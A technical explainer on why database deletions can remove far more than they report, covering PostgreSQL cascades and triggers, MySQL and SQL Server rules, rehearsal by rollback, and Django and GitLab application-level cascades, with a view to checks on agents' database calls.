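`RESTRICT` and `NO ACTION` usually both end in an error, but they can differ when the same deletion also removes the child row by another path. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, demonstrates this with a family in its guide *Cascade Deletes*. Elizabeth is in a `grandparent` table, and Charles and Diana are in a `parent` table with a cascading foreign key to her row. William is in a `child` table, and his `father` column refers to Charles.

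With only that column, deleting Elizabeth fails under `RESTRICT` and `NO ACTION`. It fails even under `NO ACTION INITIALLY DEFERRED`, which postpones the check to the end of the transaction, because William still refers to Charles then. The guide then adds a `mother` column with `ON DELETE CASCADE` that refers to Diana, and the deletion succeeds. The database deletes Charles and Diana, the cascade from Diana deletes William, and no row refers to Charles when the postponed check runs. PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 1`, although four rows were deleted.

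So adding a foreign key, which people think of as a safety measure, turned a deletion that always failed into one that removes the whole family. For a deferred `NO ACTION` key, a check should therefore compute the full set of rows that would be deleted, then look for blocking rows outside that set.

Without deferral, the result is harder to predict. According to a reply in the PostgreSQL mailing-list thread *The difference between RESTRICT and NO ACTION*, the database runs both checks at the end of the statement by default. PostgreSQL also runs cascades then, using internal triggers for both the checks and the cascades, so the outcome can depend on which comes first. This can affect even `RESTRICT`. According to a comment in PostgreSQL's source code, the SQL standard intends that check to happen at the moment of deletion, but PostgreSQL does it afterwards.

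In such a case, a check should report that a constraint may block the request and give the full count of rows that would be lost if it doesn't. It shouldn't predict an error, because that amounts to predicting that no rows will be lost.

Deferring a foreign key constraint postpones only its check. Eisentraut's *doc: Improve description of referential actions*, a revision of the PostgreSQL manual, clarifies that actions such as `CASCADE` still run as part of the deleting command, so deferral gives no extra time to react before the cascade runs.

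Later statements in the same transaction can also affect whether a delete succeeds. Lane points out in *Near-duplicate RI NO ACTION and RESTRICT triggers* that the code for `NO ACTION` looks for a new parent row with the same key. With a deferred constraint, a script could delete customer 42, insert a replacement with the same number, and commit without an error. A check that covers only the first statement would wrongly predict that the transaction will fail.

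### MySQL, SQL Server and keys that do nothing

The same graph works for other databases, but the rules for following it differ. Linear's statement wouldn't run on MySQL or SQL Server, because neither has a `CASCADE` option for `TRUNCATE`. According to canmydb's *Deferred Constraints*, MySQL also has no deferred constraints, so a child row can't get around a MySQL constraint the way William did.

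MySQL recently changed which part of the server carries out cascades. Its SQL layer interprets statements, and its storage engine, normally InnoDB, reads and writes the rows. InnoDB used to handle foreign keys by itself. The SQL layer processed the `DELETE` on the parent table, but InnoDB deleted the child rows without notifying it. According to Oracle, which develops MySQL, these deletions did not appear in the *binary log* when it was recording changes row by row. Other servers and analytics systems use that log to keep their copies up to date.

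Version 9.6, released on 20 January 2026 according to Readyset's *MySQL 9.6* (2026), moved foreign-key checks and cascades into the SQL layer. InfoQ's *MySQL 9.6 Changes Foreign Key Constraints and Cascade Handling* (2026) confirms the change. The log and the server's statistics on deleted rows now include the deleted child rows. For a transitional period, administrators can restore the old behavior with the startup setting `innodb_native_foreign_keys`.

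Oracle says the change preserves the semantics of foreign keys, so a prediction based on the schema should be the same before and after. But the change matters to anyone who tries to learn a call's effects by observation. An agent's developers who deleted a test customer on an older version and read the row-based log would have seen one deleted row, however many orders were deleted with it. According to MySQL's *Replication and Foreign Keys*, a replica that receives the parent's deletion from an InnoDB-managed source performs the cascade itself, so copies of the database usually stayed correct anyway. Other programs that read the log had no such mechanism.

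According to Oracle, MySQL aborts a statement and rolls it back if its cascades involve more than 30 tables, the default limit. A long chain could therefore produce an error where a simple graph search predicts a large deletion. MySQL 9.7 also added an optional setting that makes cascaded deletions fire the child tables' triggers.

SQL Server doesn't allow some complicated graphs. According to Microsoft's *MSSQLSERVER_1785*, a table may appear only once among all the cascading actions that one `DELETE` or `UPDATE` starts, so the server rejects with an error any new foreign key that would create a cycle or a second path to a table. Prisma's *Referential Actions*, a page for users of a database toolkit, shows the same error for an employee table in which each row refers to a manager in that table. SQL Server would also reject the shop's `posts` table because its replies cascade.

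SQL Server's restriction makes the declared cascades easier to predict, because a program that computes reach never meets a cascading cycle and never finds the same row by two paths. But the shop still wants replies to disappear with the original post. A developer who follows the error message's suggestion to use `NO ACTION` has to delete the replies in some other way, probably with a trigger or in the application. This moves the rule out of the foreign keys, where a simple query could find it, and into code, so the system as a whole may be no easier to predict.

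The catalog can also contain foreign keys that PostgreSQL doesn't enforce, as shown by the `conenforced` column in `pg_constraint`. If a key isn't enforced, a `DELETE` on the parent leaves the child rows in place, referring to a row that no longer exists. A check that follows an unenforced `CASCADE` key would therefore overestimate the deletion. For `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE`, the check should keep unenforced keys in the graph unless somebody has tested them, because the server selects keys by the table they refer to.

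Foreign key enforcement can also be turned off in ways that are easier to miss. PostgreSQL implements foreign keys with internal triggers, which a superuser can disable for one table or for the current session without changing `conenforced`. In MySQL, `SET FOREIGN_KEY_CHECKS = 0` turns off enforcement for the session. SQL Server lets an administrator disable a single key and marks it as disabled in its catalog. SQLite leaves enforcement off by default until the connecting program turns it on.

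Some of these settings belong to a session, so a check that uses its own connection may read different settings from those on the agent's connection. It would then wrongly predict a cascade or miss one. The check should read the settings through the connection that will send the request, or set them there itself.

### When the count is exact

If the check reads the complete catalog and nobody changes the schema before the statement runs, it lists exactly the tables that PostgreSQL's `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` will empty. The main complication is partitioning, in which one logical table consists of several physical ones. Truncating a table also truncates its partitions unless the statement includes `ONLY`, so the check must add them to the list. Truncating a single partition leaves the other partitions intact, but PostgreSQL still empties every referencing table completely, including rows that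 refer only to those other partitions.

A migration can also change the graph as it runs. If its first statement adds a foreign key to `customers` and its second truncates the new parent table, a check that reads the catalog beforehand will miss the connection. The check has to account for the earlier statements or run them in a test copy first.

For `DELETE`, an exact count also requires that all the relevant foreign keys be active, that no trigger alter the outcome, and that the count cover the same rows the statement will find. The method covers only what the database does by itself, so it leaves out cascades in application code. Within those limits, it calculates the set of deleted rows rather than estimating it, and the same starting rows always give the same set.

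The count most often becomes wrong because of writes made after it, like the 311th order in the earlier example. A check that controls execution can avoid this by counting and deleting in a single transaction at PostgreSQL's `REPEATABLE READ` isolation level, where every statement sees the same snapshot of the data. If the cascade then reaches an order that arrived after the count, PostgreSQL returns an error and the agent has to start again. A check that only advises the agent can't put the count and the delete in one transaction, so it should report the time of its count with the number.

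Counting can also be slow. PostgreSQL doesn't automatically index the referring columns of a foreign key, so finding 870 order lines may require reading all 160,000. A missing index can slow the cascade too. On very large tables, a check could list the affected tables immediately and count the rows later. For Linear, the list of tables would have been enough.

Missing permissions are more dangerous than slowness because they can make an incomplete result look complete. Many programs read foreign keys from `information_schema`, a standard set of catalog views, rather than from `pg_constraint`. In PostgreSQL, the `information_schema` view of referential constraints omits keys on tables where the current user has no write access. A role that may delete customers but has no rights on `orders` therefore gets a shorter list without an error. The check would then report that deleting a customer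 removes one row.

PostgreSQL carries out the cascade with the rights of the table's owner, so an agent can delete orders that it has no permission to read. If row-level security hides some of a table's rows from the agent, the count omits them but the cascade still deletes them. A check therefore needs wider read access than the agent has. If the check can't read a child table, it should report the number of affected rows there as unknown.

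`TRUNCATE` is stricter, because the user must have the `TRUNCATE` privilege on every table it empties, including those that `CASCADE` adds in PostgreSQL. Linear's first planned remedy was to revoke that privilege from every user of its production databases. It also planned automatic checks for dangerous operations in migrations and separate reviews by database administrators. Revoking the privilege is the most dependable of the three, because it would have stopped the statement even if every reviewer had approved it.

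## PostgreSQL triggers and stored procedures: predicting effects from code

The row counts for the invented shop are exact only if no trigger changes the outcome. The catalog records the effect of a foreign key as a single letter, but a trigger can run any program its author writes. A check can read most of these programs in PostgreSQL, but predicting what they will do is harder, and for some code there is no general method.

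### What the catalog records about triggers

A PostgreSQL trigger links an event on a table to a function that contains the code. The link is structured data. PostgreSQL's *pg_trigger* documents the catalog table that stores it, with columns for the table, the function, the events that fire the trigger and any extra condition. This query lists the triggers on `customers` with their source code:

```sql
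SELECT t.tgname,
       t.tgenabled,
       pg_get_triggerdef(t.oid)     AS trigger_definition,
       pg_get_functiondef(t.tgfoid) AS function_source
FROM pg_trigger t
WHERE t.tgrelid = 'customers'::regclass
  AND NOT t.tgisinternal;
```

The last line leaves out triggers that PostgreSQL generates to enforce constraints, since a check already reads those constraints from `pg_constraint`. The query has to cover every table that the foreign keys reach, because a cascade also fires the child tables' triggers. `TRUNCATE` fires only triggers declared for `TRUNCATE`, so a `DELETE` trigger that archives deleted rows won't archive the rows that `TRUNCATE` removes.

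Some columns in `pg_trigger` make it possible to rule out a trigger without reading its code. If `tgattr` lists columns, an `UPDATE` fires the trigger only when it sets one of them. `tgqual` holds the trigger's `WHEN` condition, which PostgreSQL tests before it calls the function. In `tgenabled`, `D` means disabled and `O`, the usual value, means the trigger fires unless the session is in replica mode. The session's mode is another setting to read through the agent's connection.

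A statement's effects can also depend on *rewrite rules*, which change the statement before PostgreSQL executes it. For example, a rule could replace every `DELETE` on `customers` with an `UPDATE` that marks the customer as closed. The delete triggers would then never fire, and anyone who checked only `pg_trigger` would overestimate the damage. PostgreSQL stores rules in parsed form, but the `pg_rules` view shows them as text.

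*Event triggers* fire on schema changes, such as `DROP TABLE`, but not on `DELETE`. An event trigger for drops can list everything the command dropped, including objects dropped by `CASCADE`, and cancel the command by raising an error. This makes it a useful safeguard for migrations.

An agent can also call a *stored procedure*, a program in the database that clients run by name. A request such as `CALL close_account(42)` doesn't name any table, so checking what it will change depends entirely on reading the procedure's source.

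### Function bodies stored as text

PostgreSQL stores most function bodies as plain text. For these functions, according to the PostgreSQL manual, it tracks dependencies only for properties visible from outside, such as argument types. The manual's example is a function that takes a color and looks up a note in a table of colors. PostgreSQL records that the function depends on the color type but not that it reads the table. Somebody could drop that table without a warning, and the function would fail the next time it ran.

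When somebody creates a function in the newer `BEGIN ATOMIC` form, PostgreSQL parses the body and records its dependencies, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN ATOMIC function bodies*. PostgreSQL parses other bodies again when the function runs, according to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Possible mismatch between behaviour and documentation in CREATE FUNCTION* (2026). The table that a name in one of those other bodies refers to can therefore change after someone checks the code.

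`BEGIN ATOMIC` works only for functions written in plain SQL, which PostgreSQL doesn't allow for trigger functions. The tracked dependencies can therefore cover functions that a trigger function calls, but not the trigger function itself. A check has to parse the trigger function's text and may need more than one parser. *SpecDB* (2026), a paper on generating databases with language models, notes that PostgreSQL's procedural language, PL/pgSQL, has its own parser, while PL/Perl, PL/Python and PL/Tcl each embed another language's interpreter. For a function compiled from C, the catalog holds only the name of a library file and an entry point.

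Microsoft's SQL Server records more than PostgreSQL does. Microsoft's *sys.sql_expression_dependencies* describes a view that lists the objects that procedures and triggers mention by name. Reading the view requires the `VIEW DEFINITION` permission on the database. Lori Brown, cited by Curated SQL, found that the view missed a table named only inside a string of *dynamic SQL*, which is SQL that a program assembles as it runs. Microsoft's *Understanding SQL Dependencies*, an older page, lists several kinds of query to other servers that SQL Server doesn't track. Some references can be resolved only at run time. The view marks these as ambiguous, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting SQL Dependencies*, so a check can at least flag them.

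SQL Server can also hide the code. SQLPerformance's *The Internals of WITH ENCRYPTION* describes an option that encrypts a module's stored text. `OBJECT_DEFINITION`, the function for reading source code, returns null for these modules and when the caller lacks permission. A check must treat that null as "unknown", since the trigger still runs. This problem is rarer in PostgreSQL, where by default any role that can connect can read the source of every function.

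### A delete that ends in a string

Suppose the invented shop keeps a table called `regions`, with the number of active customers in each region, and a separate price table for each region, such as `prices_iceland`. Orders and order lines still cascade from `customers`. To keep the example short, the other tables are gone, including the invoices that blocked the deletion. The shop has two triggers:

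```sql
CREATE FUNCTION count_down() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE regions SET active = active - 1
  WHERE region = OLD.region;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER customer_gone AFTER DELETE ON customers
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION count_down();

CREATE FUNCTION close_region() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF NEW.active = 0 THEN
    EXECUTE format('DELETE FROM %I', 'prices_' || NEW.region);
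  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER region_changed AFTER UPDATE ON regions
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION close_region();
```

Customer 42 is the last active customer in Iceland. When an agent deletes this customer, `customer_gone` lowers Iceland's count from 1 to 0. That update fires `region_changed`, whose function appends the region's name to `prices_` and deletes all 4,000 rows of the resulting table, `prices_iceland`. PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 1`, which counts only the customer row.

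A *static analyzer*, a program that examines code without running it, can find most of this chain:

1. Start a list with the requested event, a `DELETE` on `customers`.
2. For each event on the list, add the events that foreign keys cause, and find the triggers that the event may fire.
3. Parse the functions of those triggers, and any functions they call. Add every insert, update, delete or truncation in their code to the list.
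4. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

Like the search through foreign keys, this one always ends. Here it produces this graph, in which each arrow means "may cause":

```
DELETE customers
  -> DELETE orders -> DELETE order_lines      (foreign keys)
  -> UPDATE regions                           (customer_gone)
       -> DELETE from some table "prices_..." (region_changed,

if active = 0)
```

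The final deletion depends on data. An analyzer that reads only code has to assume that `active` may reach 0, so it reports a threat to the price tables for every customer, although for nearly all of them the trigger does nothing. Looking up Iceland's current count would show whether deleting customer 42 leads to the final deletion. Prediction is harder when one statement deletes 20 customers, because each run of the trigger uses the count left by the previous runs.

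Dynamic SQL is a more serious obstacle because the table's full name doesn't appear in the code. In this case, the analyzer can still find the prefix `prices_` in the code and report every table in the catalog whose name starts with it. This list is an overestimate but still useful. If the function took the whole name from a column, it could delete from any table that its permissions allow, and the analyzer would have to report "unknown" for that step.

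The analyzer also can't follow a call out of the database. If a trigger function calls a compiled extension, the analyzer finds the call but not what the extension does. A *foreign table*, a local name for a table on another server, is a little easier to check. The local catalog identifies the remote table, but any triggers on it are in the other server's catalog, so the check needs a second connection and permission to read that catalog.

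The open-source extension `plpgsql_check` can list the tables and functions that a PL/pgSQL function uses, so there is no need to write a parser from scratch. *Static Type Checking for Database Access Code* (2026) addresses a related problem in the programs that send SQL to a database.

### Termination, confluence and observable determinism

Database researchers studied chains like this in the 1990s in work on *active databases*, which run rules automatically when data changes. *Behavior Of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gave methods for testing a set of rules for three properties. *Termination* means that the rules can't keep setting each other off forever. *Confluence* means that the final data doesn't depend on the order in which the rules run. *Observable determinism* means that the actions visible from outside don't depend on that order either. A set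 of rules can be confluent without being observably deterministic, for example if two orders leave identical data but send a customer different emails.

The test for termination uses a *triggering graph*. Each rule is a point, and an arrow leads from one rule to another if the first rule's action can set off the second. If the graph has no cycle, the rules must terminate, because a chain of firings can never return to an earlier rule. The graph of the shop's triggers has no cycle, so they terminate.

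A cycle doesn't prove the opposite. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, give an example that really does run forever: one rule raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance rises, and another raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary rises. But they also describe a rule that sets itself off and still stops. Whenever somebody inserts a pair (X, Y) with X equal to 1, the rule inserts (Y, 0). Inserting (1, 1) leads to (1, 0) and then to (0, 0), where the condition fails. The graph has a cycle in both cases, so the simple test can't tell them apart. (In PostgreSQL, triggers that call each other endlessly usually hit the limit on nested calls, and the statement fails without changing anything.)

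Later methods use the rules' conditions to remove arrows. If one rule acts only when X is greater than 1 and passes X to a rule that requires X to be less than 1, the first can't activate the second. *Active rule termination analysis* describes a tool that tests pairs and cycles of rules in this way. Lee and Ling also removed cycles that can repeat only a limited number of times.

But these methods can't use every condition. In one of Lee and Ling's examples, a bank charges $10 for replacing a lost card, and a second rule alerts the owner if the account holds less than the charge. The charge changes the balance, so their basic method can't use the balance condition and keeps the arrow. The shop has the same problem, since `region_changed` tests a count that `customer_gone` has just changed. An analyzer therefore has to keep the arrow to the price tables. Keeping such arrows can overestimate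 the effects, but this one is correct.

Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, criticized the 1992 method for comparing rules only superficially. Their algorithm works out whether one rule's change would add, remove or alter rows in the result of another rule's condition. Two of their example rules show how confluence can fail. One raises any interest rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. If San Francisco has more than 1,000 customers, the other adds one percentage point for customers there with a balance above 5,000 and a rate below 3%. If such a customer has a rate of 1.5% and the first rule runs first, the rate goes to 2% and then to 3%. In the other order, it goes to 2.5% and stays there, because the first rule no longer applies.

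PostgreSQL avoids part of this problem by firing triggers of the same kind on the same table in alphabetical order by name. The order is predictable, but renaming a trigger can change the outcome. PostgreSQL doesn't guarantee the order in which a statement processes rows, so a row-level trigger whose effect depends on earlier rows can still produce different results from the same request.

### Why no analyzer is exact for all code

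Bailey, Dong and Ramamohanarao looked for the point at which a program can no longer decide whether rules terminate. In *Decidability and Undecidability Results for the Termination Problem of Active Database* (1998), they studied two families of restricted rule languages and found decidable and undecidable ones close to the boundary. In *On the Decidability of the Termination Problem of Active Database Systems* (2004), the largest class for which they could decide termination was able to check and repair inclusion constraints, the kind that a foreign key enforces. The boundary therefore lies somewhere beyond foreign-key maintenance but well short of a general programming language.

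Ludäscher and Lausen show in *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* that no program can decide whether rules in their language, Statelog, terminate for every possible database. The question is decidable for a given database with known contents, though in the worst case the answer may take impractically long. A pre-execution check does have a given database, but the result doesn't carry over to PL/pgSQL, whose loops, arithmetic and strings can produce new values without end.

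For general code, a short argument rules out an exact analyzer. Suppose somebody wrote one and installed it in the database as a function, `will_delete`. Given the source of any function, it correctly returns whether running that function would delete prices. Somebody else could then put this code in a function named `contrary`:

```sql
IF NOT will_delete(pg_get_functiondef('contrary'::regproc)) THEN
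  DELETE FROM prices_iceland;
END IF;
```

The function `contrary` passes its own source to the analyzer, `will_delete`, then deletes nothing if the result is true and deletes the prices if it is false. The analyzer is wrong either way, so an exact one can't exist. This is a version of the argument Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop.

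Nobody writes triggers like `contrary`, and many real ones are a few lines of ordinary updates. The argument rules out an analyzer that always gives a correct yes or no, but not one that sometimes answers "maybe". That is good enough for a check that can respond to "maybe" by refusing the call or asking a person.

### Rehearsing the statement and rolling it back

Instead of predicting what the code will do, a check can run it and undo the result. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command normally prints only the plan for a statement, without executing it or firing any triggers. With the `ANALYZE` option it really executes the statement, so the PostgreSQL manual recommends wrapping it in a transaction that ends with a rollback:

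```sql
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 42;
ROLLBACK;
```

Without the first and last lines, the deletion is usually permanent. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston told PostgreSQL's developers that this default was unfriendly because a part-time administrator might expect an "explain" command never to keep its changes. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and a guard that approves every statement beginning with `EXPLAIN` as read-only could let the deletion through.

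Below the plan, PostgreSQL prints a line for each trigger it fired. For customer 42 the lines would look roughly like this:

```
Trigger for constraint orders_customer_id_fkey on customers:
    time=2.310 calls=1
Trigger customer_gone on customers: time=6.842 calls=1
Trigger for constraint order_lines_order_id_fkey on orders:
    time=9.127 calls=310
```

The time is in milliseconds, and `calls` is the number of times the trigger ran, not the number of rows it affected. The first line has one call because the agent deleted one customer, although that call deleted 310 orders. The number 310 appears only on the last line, where PostgreSQL ran the next cascade once for each deleted order. The 870 order lines don't appear because their table has no delete trigger.

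The output also omits `region_changed`. PostgreSQL reports the triggers fired by the statement and its foreign-key cascades, but not those fired by statements inside a trigger function. The 6.842 milliseconds for `customer_gone` include the time spent emptying the price table. A person might wonder why a simple counter took so long, but `prices_iceland` doesn't appear in the output.

PostgreSQL's statistics are more useful here. The view `pg_stat_xact_user_tables` counts the rows that the current transaction has changed in each table, whatever code changed them:

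```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 42;
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
ROLLBACK;
```

| Table | Inserted | Updated | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `orders` | 0 | 0 | 310 |
| `order_lines` | 0 | 0 | 870 |
| `regions` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
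| `prices_iceland` | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Dynamic SQL is not a problem here, because PostgreSQL builds the string and runs it. The view doesn't count rows removed by `TRUNCATE`, so if the code might contain one, the check should also compare table sizes. The rehearsal should use the agent's role and settings, because a trigger may behave differently depending on who is connected.

The `SET CONSTRAINTS` line is for triggers that would otherwise wait until commit. Güttler, in *Do docs miss information about timing of triggers?*, quotes the manual's rule that a *constraint trigger* can fire at the end of the statement or of the transaction, and that this command forces pending ones to run. Without it, a rollback would discard them before they ran. Delaying a trigger can also change its effect. The documentation for django-pgtrigger, a Python library for writing PostgreSQL triggers, gives an example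 in which a program sets a trigger to be ignored during one step, but the trigger runs at the end of the transaction, when that setting no longer applies.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback reverses changes to the tables in its own database. Other effects can remain afterwards, or never happen during the rehearsal:

| Effect | What happens in the rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Sequences, which generate ID numbers | The numbers stay used, which leaves gaps |
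| Locks | Other users may have to wait until the rollback |
| `NOTIFY` messages to outside programs | PostgreSQL sends them only on commit, so the programs never react and the check misses whatever they would have done |
| Changes through `dblink`, which opens its own connection to a database | Usually permanent, because the other connection commits separately |
| Autonomous transactions in Oracle Database | Permanent, because they commit independently of the main transaction |
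| Emails and web requests sent by a function | They really go out |
| A procedure with its own `COMMIT` | It fails with an error, because PostgreSQL doesn't allow that inside an open transaction |

The gaps in ID numbers rarely matter, but the locks can cause problems. Rehearsing Linear's `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` on the production database would have blocked every read of the affected tables until the rollback. Rehearsing a large `DELETE` is also slow, because PostgreSQL does nearly all the work of the real deletion.

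Permanent outside effects are worse, because the check could cause the damage it was supposed to prevent. Static analysis should therefore come before the rehearsal. If the graph contains only table changes in ordinary SQL and PL/pgSQL, a rehearsal can safely supply the counts. If it includes `dblink`, a compiled extension or a language with network access, the check should reject the call or rehearse it on an isolated copy. The risk from dynamic SQL depends on what it can execute. The shop's `EXECUTE` can only delete from a table, even if the analysis can't tell which one, but a function that executes an arbitrary string could also call `dblink`.

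Like a row count, a rehearsal can be out of date by the time the real request runs. If the region's second-last customer leaves in between, a delete that was harmless in rehearsal becomes destructive. A check that controls the connection can avoid this by running the statement only once. It executes the `DELETE`, forces the deferred triggers, reads the counts, and then chooses between `COMMIT` and `ROLLBACK`, so the changes it counted are the ones it commits. This works well when a program applies a fixed limit within milliseconds, but badly when a person has to approve the call, because the locks remain until that person answers.

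## Django and GitLab: cascades that the database schema does not record

In many web applications, the rule that deletes child rows is in the application's source code. The database may hold a foreign key with no delete action, or no foreign key at all, so a check that reads only the catalog will miss the cascade.

### Why applications do their own cascading

Most web applications use an *object-relational mapper* (ORM), a library that presents each table as a class in code and each row as an object. A developer writes `customer.delete()`, and the ORM generates the SQL. Django, an open-source Python web framework, includes an ORM, as does Ruby on Rails, a similar framework for Ruby.

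An ORM has to work with several databases, whose rules for cascades differ. Applications also often need to do things that a foreign key can't, such as removing a file or updating a search index. Django therefore sends *signals*, which run functions that developers registered for events such as a deletion. Rails has *callbacks*, methods that run before or after an object changes. Neither runs if the database itself deletes a child row.

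### How Django deletes a customer

Here is part of the invented shop as a Django application, with a table for signed contracts:

```python
class Customer(models.Model):
    name = models.TextField()

class Order(models.Model):
    customer = models.ForeignKey(Customer, on_delete=models.CASCADE)

class OrderLine(models.Model):
    order = models.ForeignKey(Order, on_delete=models.CASCADE)

class Contract(models.Model):
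    customer = models.ForeignKey(Customer, on_delete=models.CASCADE)
    file = models.FileField()

@receiver(post_delete, sender=Contract)
def remove_file(sender, instance, **kwargs):
    instance.file.delete(save=False)
```

The last function removes a contract's file from storage after Django deletes its row. Although the `on_delete` settings look like SQL, Django only emulates the SQL behavior, according to its *Model field reference*. By default, Django creates the foreign key constraint in the database without an `ON DELETE` clause, so PostgreSQL records the action as `NO ACTION` whether the developer chose `CASCADE`, `PROTECT` (which refuses the deletion) or `SET_NULL`.

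The cascade itself is the job of a Python class called `Collector`. Debian's *File*, a copy of the deletion code from Django 5.2.5, shows how it works. Suppose customer 42 has 310 orders, 870 order lines and three contracts:

1. The collector puts the customer in a set of objects to delete.
2. It finds every foreign key that points at `Customer` and runs the function named in `on_delete`. For `CASCADE`, that function collects the orders and contracts, then repeats the search from them.
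3. Nothing depends on an order line, and no signal function is registered for one. The collector therefore saves a query that will delete the 870 lines without loading them, which Django calls a *fast delete*.
4. Django opens a transaction and sends a `pre_delete` signal for each object it has loaded.
5. It runs the fast deletes, then any updates that `SET_NULL` and similar options require.
6. It deletes the loaded objects in batches by primary key, with children before parents where it can. After deleting each model's rows, it sends their `post_delete` signals, which here remove the three contract files.

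Django deletes 1,184 rows. The catalog query from the Linear example would find only one table that could lose rows, `customers`. It would list the keys from orders and contracts as possible obstacles and would not reach the order lines. That result is correct for a `DELETE` sent as SQL, which the constraints would block, but for `customer.delete()` it misses 1,183 rows and three files.

Some of Django's options also behave differently from the SQL options of the same name. Django's `RESTRICT` works more like the deferred `NO ACTION` in Supabase's family example. If an album and its songs both cascade from an artist, deleting the artist can delete the album even though the songs refer to it with `RESTRICT`. A program that translated the setting into SQL's `RESTRICT` could wrongly predict an error.

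### Database-level options in Django 6.1

This arrangement has long surprised users. In a bug report about MySQL, a developer expected a `CASCADE` field to produce `ON DELETE CASCADE` in the table. Django's maintainers closed the report as invalid because the documentation describes how Django emulates the cascade. In *inspectdb command doesn't introspect on_delete option*, another user, Jiangshan00001, asked why Django's tool for generating models from an existing database always wrote `DO_NOTHING`. The answer was that Django had never put the rule in the database, so the tool couldn't read it back.

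Christophe Pettus proposed database-level cascades in *Add support for database-level cascading options* about 12 years before Django adopted them, arguing that databases can cascade more efficiently than Django. Django (2026) announced the feature with version 6.1 in August. A developer can now write `DB_CASCADE` instead of `CASCADE`, and Django creates the foreign key with `ON DELETE CASCADE`, so the database catalog contains the rule. Walls proposed a matching improvement to the tool that had always written `DO_NOTHING` in *Add introspection support for database-level delete options*.

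Django still runs the older options in Python, so upgrading doesn't move an application's existing cascades into the database. One reason to leave some of them in Python is that `DB_CASCADE` doesn't send deletion signals, according to Django's release notes. If the shop switched its contracts to `DB_CASCADE`, the rule would appear in the catalog, but the three files would stay in storage with no row to identify them.

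Mixing the two kinds of option can also break a cascade. Suppose orders use `DB_CASCADE` and order lines use the older `CASCADE`. The database deletes the orders without Django loading them, so Django doesn't find the order lines, and their constraint blocks the deletion. Django's `fields.E323` check rejects such combinations before the application runs, but the first release missed a case involving linking tables that Django creates automatically. In *DB_CASCADE in Django 6.1 and ManyToManyField*, cuu508 reported a foreign key error involving one of these tables, and Django extended the check to them in version 6.1.1.

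### The same deletion through the application and through SQL

For an agent, the choice of tool therefore matters as much as the choice of customer. One tool may call the application while another sends SQL to the same database:

| Request for customer 42 | Setting on the foreign keys | Rows deleted | Contract files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customer.delete()` | `CASCADE` | 1,184 | Deleted |
| SQL `DELETE` | `CASCADE` | None, because the constraints cause an error | Kept |
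| SQL `DELETE` | `CASCADE`, with `db_constraint=False` | 1, leaving 313 rows that refer to a missing customer | Kept |
| `customer.delete()` | `DB_CASCADE` | 1,184 | Kept, with no row to identify them |
| SQL `DELETE` | `DB_CASCADE` | 1,184 | Kept, with no row to identify them |

The `db_constraint=False` setting makes Django create the column without a constraint. Django's documentation warns that this can be very bad for data integrity, but suggests it for old data with invalid references and for tables split across servers.

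An agent could get around the error in the second row by deleting the dependent rows first, as with the blocking invoices earlier. The SQL would then succeed, but the files and anything else that Django's signals normally clean up would remain. In *ForeignKey.on_delete emulated only*, an old complaint to Django's developers, mischiew called the emulation dangerous when another client uses the database, and an agent with its own SQL connection is such a client.

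On PostgreSQL, Django also defers its constraint checks until commit, so the `DELETE` can report one deleted row before the transaction fails. A rehearsal has to force these checks to run early, as with deferred triggers.

In Rails, two similar method names can give different results. If the shop's customer class declares `has_many :orders, dependent: :destroy`, then calling `destroy` on a customer loads each order, runs its callbacks and deletes it with a separate SQL statement. Calling `delete_all` on a selection of customers sends a `DELETE` for them without running callbacks, so the orders either block the deletion or stay behind. A `DELETE` written by hand has the same effect. (Django's bulk delete is safer in this respect, because it still uses the collector and sends signals.)

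*Loose foreign keys*, a guide for developers of the Rails-based code-hosting platform GitLab, advises against `dependent: :destroy`, partly because the option works only when code calls `destroy` directly. It therefore misses records that a database cascade from another table removes. Loading millions of records to delete them one at a time would also be very slow.

### GitLab's loose foreign keys

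GitLab began splitting its data between two PostgreSQL servers, a main one that holds projects and another for continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests code. Each CI run is called a *pipeline*. Deleting a project should delete its pipelines, but a PostgreSQL foreign key can't refer to a table on another server.

The application could have sent deletions to both servers. However, as GitLab's *Come up with an alternative to Postgres cascading deletes/nullify* explains, a rollback on the main server would not restore rows already deleted on the other. GitLab's developers instead chose to delete the children later, using a mechanism they call a *loose foreign key*. It has three parts:

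1. A trigger on `projects` runs after a deletion. It writes the table's name and each deleted project's ID to a queue, the table `loose_foreign_keys_deleted_records`.
2. A configuration file in GitLab's source code lists the child tables and what to do with their rows.
3. A background program, the *cleanup worker*, reads the queue and the file, then deletes or changes the child rows in batches.

The entry for pipelines in the configuration file looks like this:

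```yaml
ci_pipelines:
  - table: projects
    column: project_id
    on_delete: async_delete
```

The `async_delete` setting deletes the child rows, `async_nullify` sets their referring column to NULL, and `update_column_to` writes a chosen value to a column, for example to change a package's status.

Unlike Django's cascade, this one also starts when somebody deletes a project with plain SQL, because the trigger is in the database. A program that reads the schema would find only some of the parts:

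| Part of the cascade | Where GitLab keeps it | Visible in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a project adds a row to the queue | The trigger and its function | Yes |
| Pipelines have a `project_id` column | The CI server's catalog | Yes, but without a constraint |
| Deleting a project deletes its pipelines | The configuration file | No |
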